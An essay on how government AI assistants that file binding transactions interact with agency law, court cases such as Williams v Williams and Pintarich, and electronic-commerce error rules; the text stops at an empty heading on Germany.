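# How a government AI assistant should act when it can execute binding legal transactions

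## Acting for a citizen: the parties, the steps and what makes an act binding

A government AI assistant is a program that members of the public use to deal with the state in ordinary language. Most rely on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to write replies to what people type. The most common kind explains rules and points people to the right form. A newer kind fills in the form and sends it. Ukraine's Diia.AI, for instance, issues income certificates on request. In Britain, *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), described a government-built agent that could update the address on a person's digital driving licence, register them with a new doctor and put them on the right electoral roll when they move house. Use would be optional, and DSIT gave late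 2027 as the earliest date for a national rollout.

Acts of this kind are binding transactions, which change someone's legal position once submitted. A person who gets a wrong answer about a parking fine can still check it elsewhere, but a payment made in error has already settled the fine. The long-established rules for people who act for others, such as solicitors and company directors, are called agency law. They supply most of the terms used below, although they fit software badly in places.

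### From answering to acting

A language model produces only text, so developers let it act by connecting it to other computer systems through tool calls. They give the model a list of commands, with a description of each and the details it requires. For example, a command to change the address on a licence might require the licence number and the new address. To use a command, the model writes it in a fixed format instead of writing a reply. Conventional software then checks the command's format and passes it to the register, portal or payment system, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets one system accept requests from another. The result, perhaps a reference number or an error, returns to the model as text, and the model continues from there.

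A longer job takes a series of such calls. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a holiday. The software breaks the goal into steps, such as choosing a place and finding a room within budget, and then makes the bookings. It would handle a house move the same way, but would update registers instead of booking hotels.

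The model therefore never touches the register directly. It cannot pay a fine if nobody has given it a payment tool, and the software in between can hold back a command until the citizen presses a button. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that the ordinary architecture of networked software restrains an AI agent in ways "arguably stronger" than the legal restraints on a human agent. That seems right about what an agent can access, but it is less reassuring about what the agent does with that access, since an address register that accepts any valid address will also accept the wrong one. Written instructions to the model are an even weaker restraint. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that such instructions fail in a variety of ways, and propose credentials that the receiving service can check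 for itself.

### The citizen, the department and the developer

The citizen is the principal, the person for whom the assistant acts. The operator is the department that runs the assistant and sets its rules. The developer trained the model, and that training shapes how the assistant acts in situations the operator's rules don't cover. In Britain, DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, using Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's engineers work alongside civil servants so that the government can eventually maintain the system on its own. The pilot covers jobs and careers. The Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, began experiments in March 2026 on moving from answering questions to completing tasks, so the change of address is still only planned.

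Agency law usually deals with a principal, an agent and a third party, such as a seller from whom the agent buys. It protects the third party too because otherwise, as Desai and Riedl explain, principals could keep their agents' good bargains and disown the bad ones, and soon nobody would deal with agents. With a government assistant, the third party is a register or a fine-collecting authority, so the state may, unusually, both run the assistant and be the other party to the transaction. A human agent in that position would have a conflict of interest, because the duty of loyalty requires an agent to put the principal's interests first.

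Parking penalties show how the conflict might look in practice. A council has an interest in quick payment, but the driver may have good grounds for a challenge. Swansea Council's *Guide to PCNs (penalty charge notices)* warns that payment closes the case, so drivers should not pay until the council has considered their appeal. An assistant that simply offered to settle the penalty at the discounted rate would leave out that warning, even though it said nothing false.

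The double role also has advantages. A state that runs both sides of a transaction holds the records of both, and it cannot easily claim not to know what its own assistant was allowed to do. But the state is seldom a single office. In the British plan, one department would build the assistant and the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) would keep the driving record, and a mistake could easily be left with neither taking responsibility for it.

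### One change of address, step by step

Suppose a driver signs in and types, "I've moved, please update my address with DVLA." This request is hard to interpret because *Tell DVLA you've changed address* lists five things that a mover may have to update: the driving licence, the vehicle's log book, the Direct Debit for vehicle tax, the papers for a private number plate not on a vehicle, and a trailer's registration certificate. Updating the Direct Debit requires a phone call. A student living away at university doesn't have to tell DVLA, provided the agency can still reach them at their permanent address. The same request could therefore properly lead to several transactions or to none.

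Suppose the driver means the licence. The assistant prepares a draft based on DVLA's conditions in *Change the address on your driving licence*. The applicant must live in Great Britain and not be banned from driving. The service cannot take an address abroad, and anyone changing their name at the same time has to apply by post. Changing the address is free, but a new photograph costs £14.

Next, the citizen confirms the transaction by reviewing and approving the finished application, which shows the record it will change, the new address and the price. Agreeing to "some help with moving" at the start of the conversation is not confirmation, because the citizen had no terms to review then. The assistant then submits the application through a tool call. DVLA sends a confirmation email, and the new licence should arrive within a week.

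Updating the licence legally fulfils the driver's duty to tell DVLA of a move, and failing to do so can bring a fine of up to £1,000. It also means that officials will use the new address, but only where they rely on the licence record. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Parking (England)* explains that councils post parking penalties to the vehicle's registered keeper. The keeper's address is recorded separately, in the log book. If the assistant changed only the licence and reported that the driver's address was up to date, the next penalty would still go to the old house. An unanswered penalty can increase, become a registered debt and eventually be passed to bailiffs.

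An entry that is wrong because of an error of interpretation can be corrected with another free application, but it may have serious consequences months later, and undoing those can require going to court. TfL (Transport for London), in its advice on reopening cases, describes people whom magistrates convicted in their absence, including some who had moved and never saw the notice. For minor charges that a single magistrate decides on paper, the *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980* gives the person 21 days from learning of the case to serve a statutory declaration, a formal statement that they did not know of it. This makes the proceedings that followed the notice void. A court may accept a late declaration if it was unreasonable to expect one in time. The charge still stands, however, and under the procedure in *Appeal a magistrates’ court decision* a second hearing may result in a larger fine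 or more penalty points.

### Whose act is it?

Whether a transaction binds the citizen depends first on actual authority, which is what the principal has in fact permitted. Desai and Riedl give the example of a manager who, at 3 p.m., tells an employee to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and leaves no chance for questions. The employee pays $150 for a courier when other services charge $100 and $75. Although the manager never mentioned price, the employee probably had authority to spend the money, because a reasonable person in that position would have understood the instruction to allow it. Lawyers call this implied authority and count it as part of actual authority. By the same test, a request to change the address on a licence covers looking up the postcode but hardly covers buying a £14 photograph.

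Apparent authority protects third parties by giving an agent the authority they may reasonably believe the agent has, based on how the principal has presented the agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she may agree to take new products for the bar. Even if the owner has privately forbidden new products, the bar may still have to honour the deal. The manager's assurance alone would not be enough, because *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) defines the doctrine as requiring a representation through the principal's words or conduct. Here, the owner made that representation by putting her in charge of the bar. The High Court relied heavily on the same idea in *Williams v Williams* (2024), where a final divorce order stood although the wife's solicitors had applied for it by mistake and without her instructions.

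It is unclear how a court would apply the doctrine to a government assistant. A registry that receives an application through a citizen's verified account has some reason to treat it as the citizen's own. But the state presented the assistant to the public as fit to act, so it seems odd for the state then to claim the protection the law gives to an innocent outsider.

Ratification is approval after the fact. Suppose a neighbour accepts a roofer's quote for your roof while you are abroad, without asking you. If you come home, read the quote and tell the roofer to carry on, the contract binds you as if you had authorised it from the start. But you have to know what you are approving. A department would therefore be unwise to treat a citizen's silence after a confirmation email as consent to something its assistant did without permission, because the citizen may never have opened the email.

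In most legal systems, all this applies to software only by analogy. The Law Commission notes that AI has no legal personality, so it cannot hold rights or duties of its own. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents at common law. Desai and Riedl's reason is that legal agency rests on mutual consent, which software cannot give. Some scholars would still treat programs as "constructive agents". Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, warns that this could release the people behind a system from liability when it does something unexpected, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority.

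It is safer to look for the person or body responsible. Desai and Riedl recount a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. That case was about advice from a company, so it is only indirect evidence of how the law would treat a filing by a government department. International rules leave the same gap. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, from the United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL), has an article on who an automated system's actions are attributed to, but the law covers only forming and performing contracts, and altering a public register is usually neither. The terms of agency law are still useful for asking what the citizen permitted and what the register could rely on, as long as nobody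 takes them to mean that the program itself is responsible for the result.

### Five transactions and four questions

How much this matters depends on the transaction. The table uses British rules, except for the income certificate, which is a general example.

| Transaction | Whom an error harms | How soon it takes effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income certificate | The citizen, and any lender or benefits office that relies on it | On issue, though the harm waits until someone relies on it | Issue a correct one and tell whoever received the first |
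| Change of address on a driving licence | The citizen, who may miss official post | When DVLA updates the record; the harm may surface months later | Apply again, free; go to court if a conviction has followed |
| Payment of a parking penalty | The citizen, who loses the chance to challenge it | At once, because payment closes the case | No routine step; the citizen must persuade the authority to refund it |
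| Closing a limited company | Owners, staff and creditors | At dissolution, when remaining assets pass to the Crown | Withdraw before dissolution; afterwards, apply to restore the company |
| Final divorce order | Both spouses, and anyone who relies on their status, such as a new husband or wife | Within minutes, in the online system | Almost never possible if the court followed the correct procedure |

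The sum at stake is a poor guide to the last column. Closing a company is, for a while, easier to stop than paying a parking penalty, though it sounds far more serious. *Strike off your limited company from the Companies Register* says that a majority of the directors must sign the application, but a single director can sign to withdraw it while the company is still on the register. Restoring a company after it has been dissolved is slow. *Restore your dissolved company* lists the requirements as missing accounts, fees, penalties and, if the company had assets, a waiver letter from the office that handles ownerless property. If the registrar refuses, the owners may have to seek a court order.

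Confirmation covers what the citizen must see and approve before the assistant submits anything, and whether every transaction needs the same treatment. Pausing to ask often does the citizen very little harm, as when an assistant checks whether a driver accepts a TfL penalty. TfL halves the penalty to £80 for payment within 14 days, and a driver who challenges it in writing within those 14 days keeps the discount while TfL decides.

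An instruction can be ambiguous, so the assistant has to judge when it is clear enough to act on. "Update my address" could refer to five different things at DVLA alone, and asking about each of them every time would soon make the assistant as tedious to use as the forms it replaced.

Authority covers whether the citizen may take an action at all and how far the assistant's permission extends. One director acting alone cannot close a company that has three directors. Swansea accepts challenges to a penalty only from the vehicle's registered keeper, so a husband who was driving his wife's car cannot contest the penalty in his own name, even if he clearly confirms that he wants to.

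Finally, reversibility is how far, how fast and at what cost someone can undo the result. It affects the other three, because a guess that would be reasonable for a certificate, which the department can reissue the same afternoon, would be reckless for a divorce.

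## The wrong divorce: Williams v Williams and acts that cannot be undone

A divorce in England and Wales takes two court orders. The conditional order establishes that the applicant is entitled to a divorce, and the final order, available about six weeks later, ends the marriage. On 3 October 2023 an employee of Vardags, a London law firm, meant to apply for a final order for one client but opened the file of another, Mrs Williams, by mistake. The application reached the online portal of HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS) at 5.14 p.m., and the portal issued the order at 5.35. It ended Mrs Williams's marriage of 22 years, although she had given no instructions and knew nothing about the application.

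No AI was involved in this case, but an assistant with access to many people's records could also pick the wrong one and then do everything else correctly, as the employee did. When the High Court refused to set the order aside, it considered what the court could rely on when it received the application, so the reason for the agent's mistake made no difference. A judge might find grounds to treat a program differently, since software is not an agent in law, but citizens should not have to count on that.

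### The attempt to undo it

The couple had separated in January 2023 and were still disputing their finances in court. A final order made before such a dispute is settled may prejudice one spouse's financial claims, according to Elizabeth Wark, a barrister writing for the Transparency Project, a charity that explains family justice. Mr Williams was worried about his will and his tax.

Vardags noticed the mistake on 5 October and applied the next day to cancel the order. It told the court there was no need to serve the application on the husband, and wrote to his solicitors only on 11 October. On 17 October a deputy district judge made an order without a hearing. The order was apparently intended to cancel the divorce, but it lacked the words to do so. Vardags found this order on the portal three weeks later and told the husband's solicitors that the couple were still married. He did not accept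 that, and for months he did not know whether he was married.

Sir Andrew McFarlane, the President of the High Court's Family Division, heard the case in March 2024. He set aside the October order because the husband had received no formal notice. He therefore had to decide again whether the divorce should stand, and in April he ruled that it should.

### Why the divorce stood

Mrs Williams's barrister, Richard Todd KC, argued that a court should cancel an order that someone had applied for by mistake, and he offered several procedures for doing it. One was the slip rule, which lets a court correct an accidental slip in a judgment or order. If a judge awards £10,000 and the typed order reads £1,000, the court can correct the figure. McFarlane found no such slip, because the error was in the application. The court had received an application for a final order and had issued one, so nothing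 suggested that the order differed from what the court intended.

Todd also relied on the court's general power to vary or revoke its orders. McFarlane had favoured using that power in an earlier case, where a divorce decree gave the wrong date for the marriage. But he held that a procedure for changing orders does not settle whether the law allows a court to undo this kind of order. To answer that question, he turned to earlier rulings on divorce, especially *Shahzad v Mazher* (2020), in which the Court of Appeal had reviewed them.

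Those rulings distinguish a void divorce, which never had any legal effect, from a voidable one, which stands unless a court chooses to set it aside. Both kinds involved a procedural error, such as never sending the divorce papers to the other spouse. Todd did not dispute that no court had, in any reported case, undone a divorce granted after a correct procedure.

He did argue that this procedure could not count, because Mrs Williams had never agreed to it. Without her instructions, he said, the firm had no authority to apply, so the court had no power to grant the application. He asked McFarlane to imagine a "shotgun divorce", in which a violent husband forces his wife to apply on the portal, and argued that a court could surely undo that. McFarlane answered that the firm had general authority to act for Mrs Williams and that the court was entitled to treat its application as hers. In agency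 law, the firm lacked actual authority for this act but had apparent authority, because she had appointed it to handle her divorce. The husband's barrister, James Ewins KC, accepted that fraud or duress might be different, and McFarlane did not have to decide the point.

McFarlane also gave great weight to the public interest. Todd thought that a person's marital status was too important to rest on a mistake, but McFarlane saw its importance as a reason to uphold final orders. A final order settles the couple's status for everyone else as well. Either of them may then remarry, and the new marriage would be void if a court later cancelled the divorce. McFarlane was therefore very reluctant to open "a potential third stage", in which a divorced person could return and say that the application had been a mistake. He added that he would have let the order stand even if it had been voidable.

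Todd had described the error as clicking the wrong button, but McFarlane corrected this. A solicitor first selects one of the firm's open cases. Several screens follow, each prominently showing the parties' names, and the last asks the user to confirm the request. The employee selected the wrong case and then went through every later screen with "Williams v Williams" on it. This counts against the firm, but it also shows a weakness in how the portal asks for confirmation. The names on each screen came from the file the employee had already chosen. A user could therefore catch the mistake only by comparing them with the client's instructions, and people who see the same prompt many times tend to stop reading it.

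### Criticism of the ruling

Family lawyers disagreed about the result. In *‘Computer says no’ divorce case divides family lawyers*, Elliott (2024) quotes James Stewart of Penningtons Manches Cooper, who thought the court should have corrected the mistake unless that would hurt third parties. Nick Manners of Payne Hicks Beach replied, in effect, that McFarlane had correctly applied binding precedents.

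In the Law Gazette's *Founder and president of Vardags, London*, Ayesha Vardag argued that nobody should be divorced without intending it, and that a court should undo an admitted mistake when nobody has relied on it. She also said that court staff had told the firm that such errors happen "a fair bit" on the new system. If so, the problem goes beyond this case, though she had a stake in the matter and gave no figures.

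Her point about reliance is good, because probably nobody had acted on the order in the three days before the firm asked to cancel it. But if proof of a mistake could undo a recent divorce, nobody could safely rely on any recent divorce. Even the spouses' agreement might not be enough to undo one. Ewins argued that a couple cannot cancel a final order by consent, and Wark wonders what a court would do if the tax authority relied on a divorce that both spouses called a mistake. The firm had also weakened its case by writing to the husband's solicitors on 26 October that it had no interest in pursuing its application for the moment and that the divorce would almost certainly stand.

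Roger McCarthy KC attacks the court's reasoning in a commentary subtitled *The case that went wrong*. He argues that the firm's general authority was irrelevant because it did not extend to the one act before the court. That would be right if the test were actual authority, but the court relied on apparent authority. His point about the paperwork is stronger. The application form, he writes, has the solicitor declare that the client has authorised the signature. Here that declaration was false, so the procedure was not regular. Neither side raised this in court, and the argument might have failed anyway, because the court in the earlier case of *Callaghan v Hanson-Fox* upheld a divorce even though the husband alleged that his wife had sworn a false statement to get it.

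Vardag believed a higher court would overturn the ruling, but she saw little point in appealing because the wife had wanted a divorce and had got one. McCarthy's broader complaint is that the ruling left a blameless client without a remedy. The husband's side suggested that the wife could sue her solicitors for negligence, though money would not restore the marriage. A citizen whose government assistant made the same mistake might struggle even to work out whom to sue.

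### Seventy-nine applications, one day early

Eight months later McFarlane heard a case caused by an error in the court's own software. Nobody may apply for a divorce in the first year of marriage, and the courts have long counted this period as a year and a day. A couple who married on 1 April 2021 could therefore apply from 2 April 2022. Between April and November 2022, the error let people apply through the portal on the anniversary itself. McFarlane and Roberts (2024), in *The Lord Chancellor v 79 Divorced Couples*, had to decide the status of 79 divorces that began this way and reached a final order. At least 11 of the people involved had since remarried.

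Older rulings suggested that the divorces were void. In 1990 the High Court had reached that conclusion about a divorce begun within the first year of marriage, however honest the mistake. McFarlane and Roberts declined to follow that approach. They held that when a statute sets a requirement but doesn't state what happens if someone breaches it, a court must ask what Parliament would have intended, given the effects on the people involved and on the public. Treating these divorces as void because of a single day would have invalidated the later marriages, cast doubt on the status of any children born since, and undone court orders about homes and pensions. The judges found it inconceivable that Parliament had wanted this.

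They therefore held that the divorces were voidable, not void. None of the 158 former spouses had opposed the government's request for declarations that the marriages had ended. The court gave them until the end of January 2025 to object, and said it would make the declarations for every couple who did not object.

The 79 couples wanted their divorces despite the faulty procedure, whereas the client in *Williams* had not authorised an application that was procedurally in order. The same concern for certainty counted in the couples' favour and against Mrs Williams. The later ruling in the couples' case weakens part of the reasoning in *Williams*, because the judges departed from *Shahzad* where it relied on fine distinctions about a court's jurisdiction. That may make it slightly easier to argue that an unauthorised application makes a divorce voidable, but the argument would probably not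 have helped Mrs Williams, since McFarlane would have let a voidable order stand.

The 79 divorces are in some ways the closer parallel for a government assistant, because the state's own system accepted applications that the law did not allow. If an assistant files for someone who is not yet eligible, the result may likewise stand until a court decides otherwise.

### What would have caught these mistakes

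The portal still seems to work much as it did. In *Apply for a final order*, updated in July 2026, HMCTS tells solicitors acting for a sole applicant to answer "Yes" when asked whether the applicant wants a final order. Answering "No" produces an error message. They then check a summary and select "Save and continue", which is their last chance to change their minds. The court normally processes the order within 24 hours, and in a standard case no judge or legal adviser looks at it. The guide describes no message to the client and no waiting period. HMCTS's (2022) update log for the wider set of guides lists changes after the ruling to fees and the steps for proving service, but none to confirmation. Alex Davies-Jones (2026), a justice minister, told Parliament that the government had no plans for a further review of the law on dissolving marriages, although her answer did not concern the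 portal.

Couples who apply jointly have more protection. Both must apply for the final order, and if one does not, the other has to give notice and wait 14 days before applying alone. So the portal can already handle a second person's approval and a delay. Whoever builds an assistant would have to add them for other applications.

The simplest safeguard is to limit which records the assistant can open. As McFarlane pointed out, people who handle their own divorce cannot make Vardags's mistake, because the portal gives them access only to their own case. An assistant that could open only the signed-in citizen's records would have the same protection. But carers and others who act for someone else would need a separate arrangement.

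An assistant that handles several people's cases should check identity against a second source. The portal lets solicitors pick a case from a list or search for it by a 16-digit reference number. If Vardags's software had required the number from the client's written instructions, and had blocked the application unless it matched the open file, it would have caught the error in *Williams*, provided that the firm had written instructions from the other client. The check would have taken a few seconds of typing and required the firm to record instructions properly. It would not have stopped the 79 early applications, because those were all in the right names and could only be caught by checking the dates correctly.

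Wark proposes that when a solicitor applies for a final order, the client should receive a text or email and have to confirm the details on their own device. Mrs Williams would have received an unexpected message about her divorce and would presumably have refused. With an AI assistant, the system that submits the application should send the message and take the details from the application itself, because a message written by the assistant could repeat the assistant's mistake. This check would delay the application until the client replies, and it would be difficult for people who have no phone of their own. It also gives little protection against coercion, since a violent husband can stand over his wife while she confirms. Nor would it have stopped the 79 couples' applications, because they would have gladly confirmed. As an alternative, Wark suggests that two members of the firm check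 each application, much as two nurses check a dangerous drug. This requires nothing extra from the client but takes staff time, and it works only if the second person looks at the client's instructions as well as the screen.

Holding an irreversible application for a set time before submitting it lets people withdraw it while that is still easy. Vardags noticed its mistake between about 31 and 55 hours after applying, so a 24-hour hold would have been too short, but a 72-hour hold would have worked. Three days adds little to a divorce that almost always takes at least six months, though someone who is dying or about to remarry would need a way to skip the hold. A hold is also compatible with McFarlane's ruling, because he objected to reopening a divorce after the final order.

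But a delay helps only if someone uses it to check for mistakes. The 79 couples all waited at least 20 weeks before their conditional orders. Staff checked the applications at the start, and a legal adviser had to certify each case before a judge made the order. The judges worked through lists of several hundred cases and had no time to consider them individually. One judge and one legal adviser each spotted an early application, but HMCTS found 96 when it ran a proper search. A hold should therefore begin with a notice telling the citizen what is about to happen and how to stop it. Post may be too slow, since HMCTS wrote to Mr Williams on the day of the order and he learned of his divorce eight days later.

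In both cases, people also made matters worse after finding the mistake. Vardags tried to cancel the order without giving the husband a hearing, and the defective order that followed prolonged the confusion. HMCTS learned of one early application in November 2022 and repaired the software, but did not look for others. McFarlane and Roberts thought that a proper investigation then would have spared all or nearly all of the 79 couples. Four more early applications got through after the repair because the applicants had entered the wrong wedding date and staff corrected it without noticing that the right date made the application premature. An assistant should therefore repeat its eligibility checks whenever a fact changes and promptly report any error to everyone affected, including the other side. The operator needs an audit log it can search for other citizens in the same position, because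 a software fault can affect every case that meets the same conditions.

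## Laws that let people correct mistakes made through automated systems

Mrs Williams had no way to take back an application that someone else had made in her name. A shopper who types the wrong quantity into a website may be better off, because several electronic commerce laws let people undo mistakes they make when dealing with an automated system. Most of these laws concern contracts, and it is uncertain how far they apply to filings with a government office. They are still useful for judging an assistant, because the right to undo a mistake often depends on how the system was built, especially whether it let the person check what they were sending.

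### The American rule

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every American state except New York has adopted, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. The Act calls a program that works without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent". The drafters regarded such a program as a tool and held its user responsible for the results. They had in mind programs that follow preset instructions, but in their comments they also foresaw artificial intelligence that acts "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to adapt the definition.

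Section 14 confirms that these programs can make contracts. If a carmaker's computer orders parts and the supplier's computer accepts, the companies have a contract even if no employee saw the order. A person can also make a contract with a program, for example by freely clicking a button that they know, or have reason to know, will complete the deal. The intention that a contract normally requires comes from how people programmed and used the machine.

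Section 10 deals with mistakes. An individual may cancel the effect of an erroneous electronic record if all of these conditions hold:

1. The individual made the error, and made it while dealing with another person's electronic agent.
2. That agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
3. On learning of it, the individual promptly tells the other party about the error and that they did not intend to be bound.
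4. They take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, or to destroy it if the other party asks.
5. They have not used what they received or had any benefit from it.

Suppose a buyer types 1,000 instead of 100 and the seller's website immediately accepts the order. Two people dealing with each other would have had more chance to catch the error before the goods shipped, so the drafters limited the right to correct such mistakes to dealings with machines. The parties cannot waive this right by agreement. Minnesota's version, enacted in 2000 and published by the state's Revisor of Statutes, also prohibits such waivers.

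The second condition matters most for design. The drafters wanted to encourage safeguards, such as a "confirmation screen" that repeats the order. Once buyers have had that chance to correct the order, they lose the right, even if they overlook the extra zero again. They must then rely on the general law of mistake, which in some legal systems requires proof that the other side knew or should have known of the error. According to the explanatory note in UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007), this is almost impossible to prove when the other side is an automated process. A conversational assistant might make proof easier, because an earlier message in the transcript could show what the citizen meant.

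The fifth condition can also be harsh. Someone who orders information by mistake cannot cancel after gaining access to it, because the drafters count access alone as a benefit.

### Does the Act cover filings with government?

The Act probably covers many transactions made through a government assistant. It defines a transaction as an interaction between people about business, commercial or governmental affairs, and it counts a government agency as a person. Both sides must have agreed to deal electronically, but they can show this by their conduct, and an agency that offers an assistant for filing forms has presumably agreed. The Act does not cover purely one-sided acts, such as making a will.

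Three further sections, which states may omit, let agencies decide whether to accept electronic records and what format, signature and checks to require. The commissioners explain that the rest of the Act, including section 10, applies to government transactions even in states that omit them.

It is less certain that a citizen could use section 10 to cancel a filing. The drafters' examples of error involve purchases, and their note on government is mainly about making electronic records valid. The Act also leaves other laws in force, so a registry might argue that its own statute provides the only way to withdraw an application. That argument would be strongest where outsiders rely on the register.

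### One wrong filing, two assistants

Suppose section 10 does apply. Ana owns two companies, Northside Bakery and Northside Catering, and wants to dissolve the catering company. She mistakenly types "dissolve Northside Bakery" into the state's assistant, which files the application immediately.

Ana has a good case for cancelling the filing. The state runs the assistant, so she made her error while dealing with another person's electronic agent, and the assistant gave her no chance to notice the error. She can cancel the filing if she tells the registry promptly, returns any certificate and has gained nothing from the dissolution. If the assistant had first shown her an application headed "Northside Bakery", she would have lost this right by approving it.

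Suppose that Ana correctly types "dissolve Northside Catering" and the assistant picks the bakery instead. Section 10 gives her no such right, because she made no error. The drafters call this a system error and leave it mainly to the general law of mistake. It seems strange that a citizen who mistypes should have a clearer right than one whose correct instruction the software gets wrong. But Ana may do better to argue that the application was never hers. Section 9 attributes a record to a person if it was the act of that person or their electronic agent. If the assistant is the state's electronic agent, the application it made up is the state's act. The registry might reply, as the court held in *Williams*, that it was entitled to treat the application as hers.

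With a language model, it can be hard to tell whether the person or the assistant made the mistake. If Ana types "close Northside", she may have been too vague, or the assistant may have guessed too quickly. The drafters were thinking of order forms, where it is clear whether a person who wants 100 widgets typed 100.

The answer changes again if Ana uses her own commercial AI agent to file through the registry's portal. The application counts as her act because the agent is her tool. If the agent picks the wrong company, the software has made the mistake, and section 10's right of cancellation covers only mistakes by individuals. If Ana mistyped, she was dealing with her own agent, not the registry's. Either way, she probably has to rely on the law of mistake or make a claim against the company that supplied the agent. The registry may also have shown a confirmation screen that only the agent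 read.

Another part of section 10 could help Ana. It applies when two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it. The party that followed it can cancel a record if the other would have caught the error by following it too. This covers mistakes by machines as well as people. Suppose the registry's terms require it to check that the company's name and number match before it accepts an application. If Ana's agent sent the catering company's number with the bakery's name, and the registry skipped the check, Ana could cancel the filing. If her agent had skipped a check that the terms required of it, the registry could cancel instead. A department that expects filings from private agents therefore has good reason to publish such a procedure.

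### Three other approaches

The 2005 UN convention has a rule much like the American one. UNCITRAL's 2024 model law on automated contracting adds an optional rule for unexpected actions by the software itself. France's 2018 law "for a State at the service of a society of trust" takes a different approach, protecting people who make honest mistakes in dealing with the administration.

| Rule | Whose mistake | What the person can do | What defeats the claim | Government filings |
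|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Act, section 10 | An individual's, made with another person's system | Cancel the effect of the record | A chance to correct it, late notice or any benefit received | Probably, but untested here |
| UN convention, article 14 | An individual's, made with another party's system | Withdraw the part containing the error | A chance to correct it, late notice or a material benefit received | No, only cross-border contracts, and not consumers' |
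| UNCITRAL model law, article 8 | An automated system's | Stop the other party relying on the act | The act was foreseeable, or the other party had no reason to suspect it | No, only contracts |
| French right to error | A person's, made in good faith | Correct it without a penalty | Bad faith, fraud or failure to correct it in time | Yes |

The convention lets a person withdraw only the faulty part of a message. In a house move, a person could withdraw one wrong entry without undoing four correct ones. They could not replace the error with what they meant, because UNCITRAL thought a right to correct would burden operators and could force a seller to keep an offer open. UNCITRAL also considered requiring every automated system to let people correct errors. It decided against this because countries punish failures to do so in very different ways, and instead gave the person who made the error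 a remedy. Unlike the American Act, the convention lets the parties agree to exclude its rule.

If the model law applied to filings, its rule could help someone in Ana's position whose own agent had gone wrong. The rule attributes an act to the person who used the system, even if the result was unexpected. But the other party cannot rely on the act if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The rule covers programming errors and interference by outsiders. It also covers a system that works as designed but produces a surprising result, which is the usual worry with language models.

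The second requirement is hard to meet. If an agent renewed the bakery's food licence and applied to dissolve the bakery two minutes later, a registry that saw both requests might have reason to question the second. But nothing in the application for Mrs Williams's divorce would have shown that it was a mistake. UNCITRAL made the rule optional because many of its members thought existing contract law could deal with such cases.

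 Its guide adds that a separate rule could also interfere with established national principles.

The two UN rules may soon appear in one text. In May 2026 the secretariat of UNCITRAL (2026) circulated a draft that combines UNCITRAL's texts on electronic commerce. The draft would cover commerce and "trade-related services", which could include dealings with customs authorities. Both rules on mistakes would still apply only to contracts, but the secretariat suggested that the rule on attribution might apply more widely. If states adopted the rules with those scopes, it would be easier to hold a trader to an automated customs filing, but the trader would have no matching right to withdraw it.

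The French right is the only one of the four written for dealings with the administration. It protects a person who breaks a rule for the first time or makes a factual error in reporting their circumstances. If they correct the mistake, either unprompted or when asked and by the deadline set, the administration may not fine them or withhold a benefit they are owed. The administration must prove any bad faith or fraud it alleges. The right has exceptions, including for rules that protect health, safety and the environment.

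This right still applies after a claimant has approved a confirmation screen, because approving a summary with the wrong income on it is still an honest mistake. Using a careless AI agent would probably not count as bad faith either, since the legal term covers only deliberate breaches. But the right removes only the penalty, so the claimant must still repay any benefit they were not entitled to. It would not help Ana, whose problem is a dissolved company rather than a fine.

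### When the state's own system makes the mistake

A government system can also send something the government did not intend. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. Two weeks later the office wrote that it agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this "payout figure" included interest. Mr Pintarich paid the lump sum on the last day.

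The officer handling the case had entered details into a template, and a computer had produced the letter. He had not read it before it went out and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got there. A few days earlier, he had written in a note that the tax should be paid "whilst we consider the remission of general interest charged". In 2016 the tax office waived only a very small part of the interest. Mr Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive all the interest and could not decide again.

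He lost by two judges to one. All three agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the payment would settle both the tax and the interest. But the majority held that there had been no decision, because no official had gone through a mental process to reach one, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal because it considered the appeal unlikely to succeed.

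Justice Kerr, who dissented, accepted that decisions usually involve such a process but denied that they must. He noted that people sometimes make decisions that don't match their intentions, and that the slip rule exists partly for that reason. The majority had taken its test from a case about when a refugee tribunal had finished deciding, where nobody doubted that the tribunal had considered the matter. He also pointed out that Mr Pintarich had no reason to suspect that the letter was not what it seemed.

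Kerr's view is more convincing for a government that issues documents by machine. A citizen can read a letter but cannot know whether anybody thought about it before sending it. The majority's test lets the state benefit from its own failure to check, and could leave a citizen with no "decision" to challenge when a machine refuses something. *Deliberation and automation*, an academic reply to the case, calls for a flexible, modern interpretation of "decision". The tax office could have argued that it had made an invalid decision and could therefore make it again, but it chose not to. That argument would at least have required it to explain what was wrong with the letter.

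Mr Pintarich's case looks even worse when compared with *Williams*. The English court held a blameless woman to an application she had never authorised, while Mr Pintarich could not hold the tax office to a letter it had sent. Some Australian statutes, including the law on registering business names, avoid the problem by treating a computer program's decision as the agency's own.

### Germany and the GDPR

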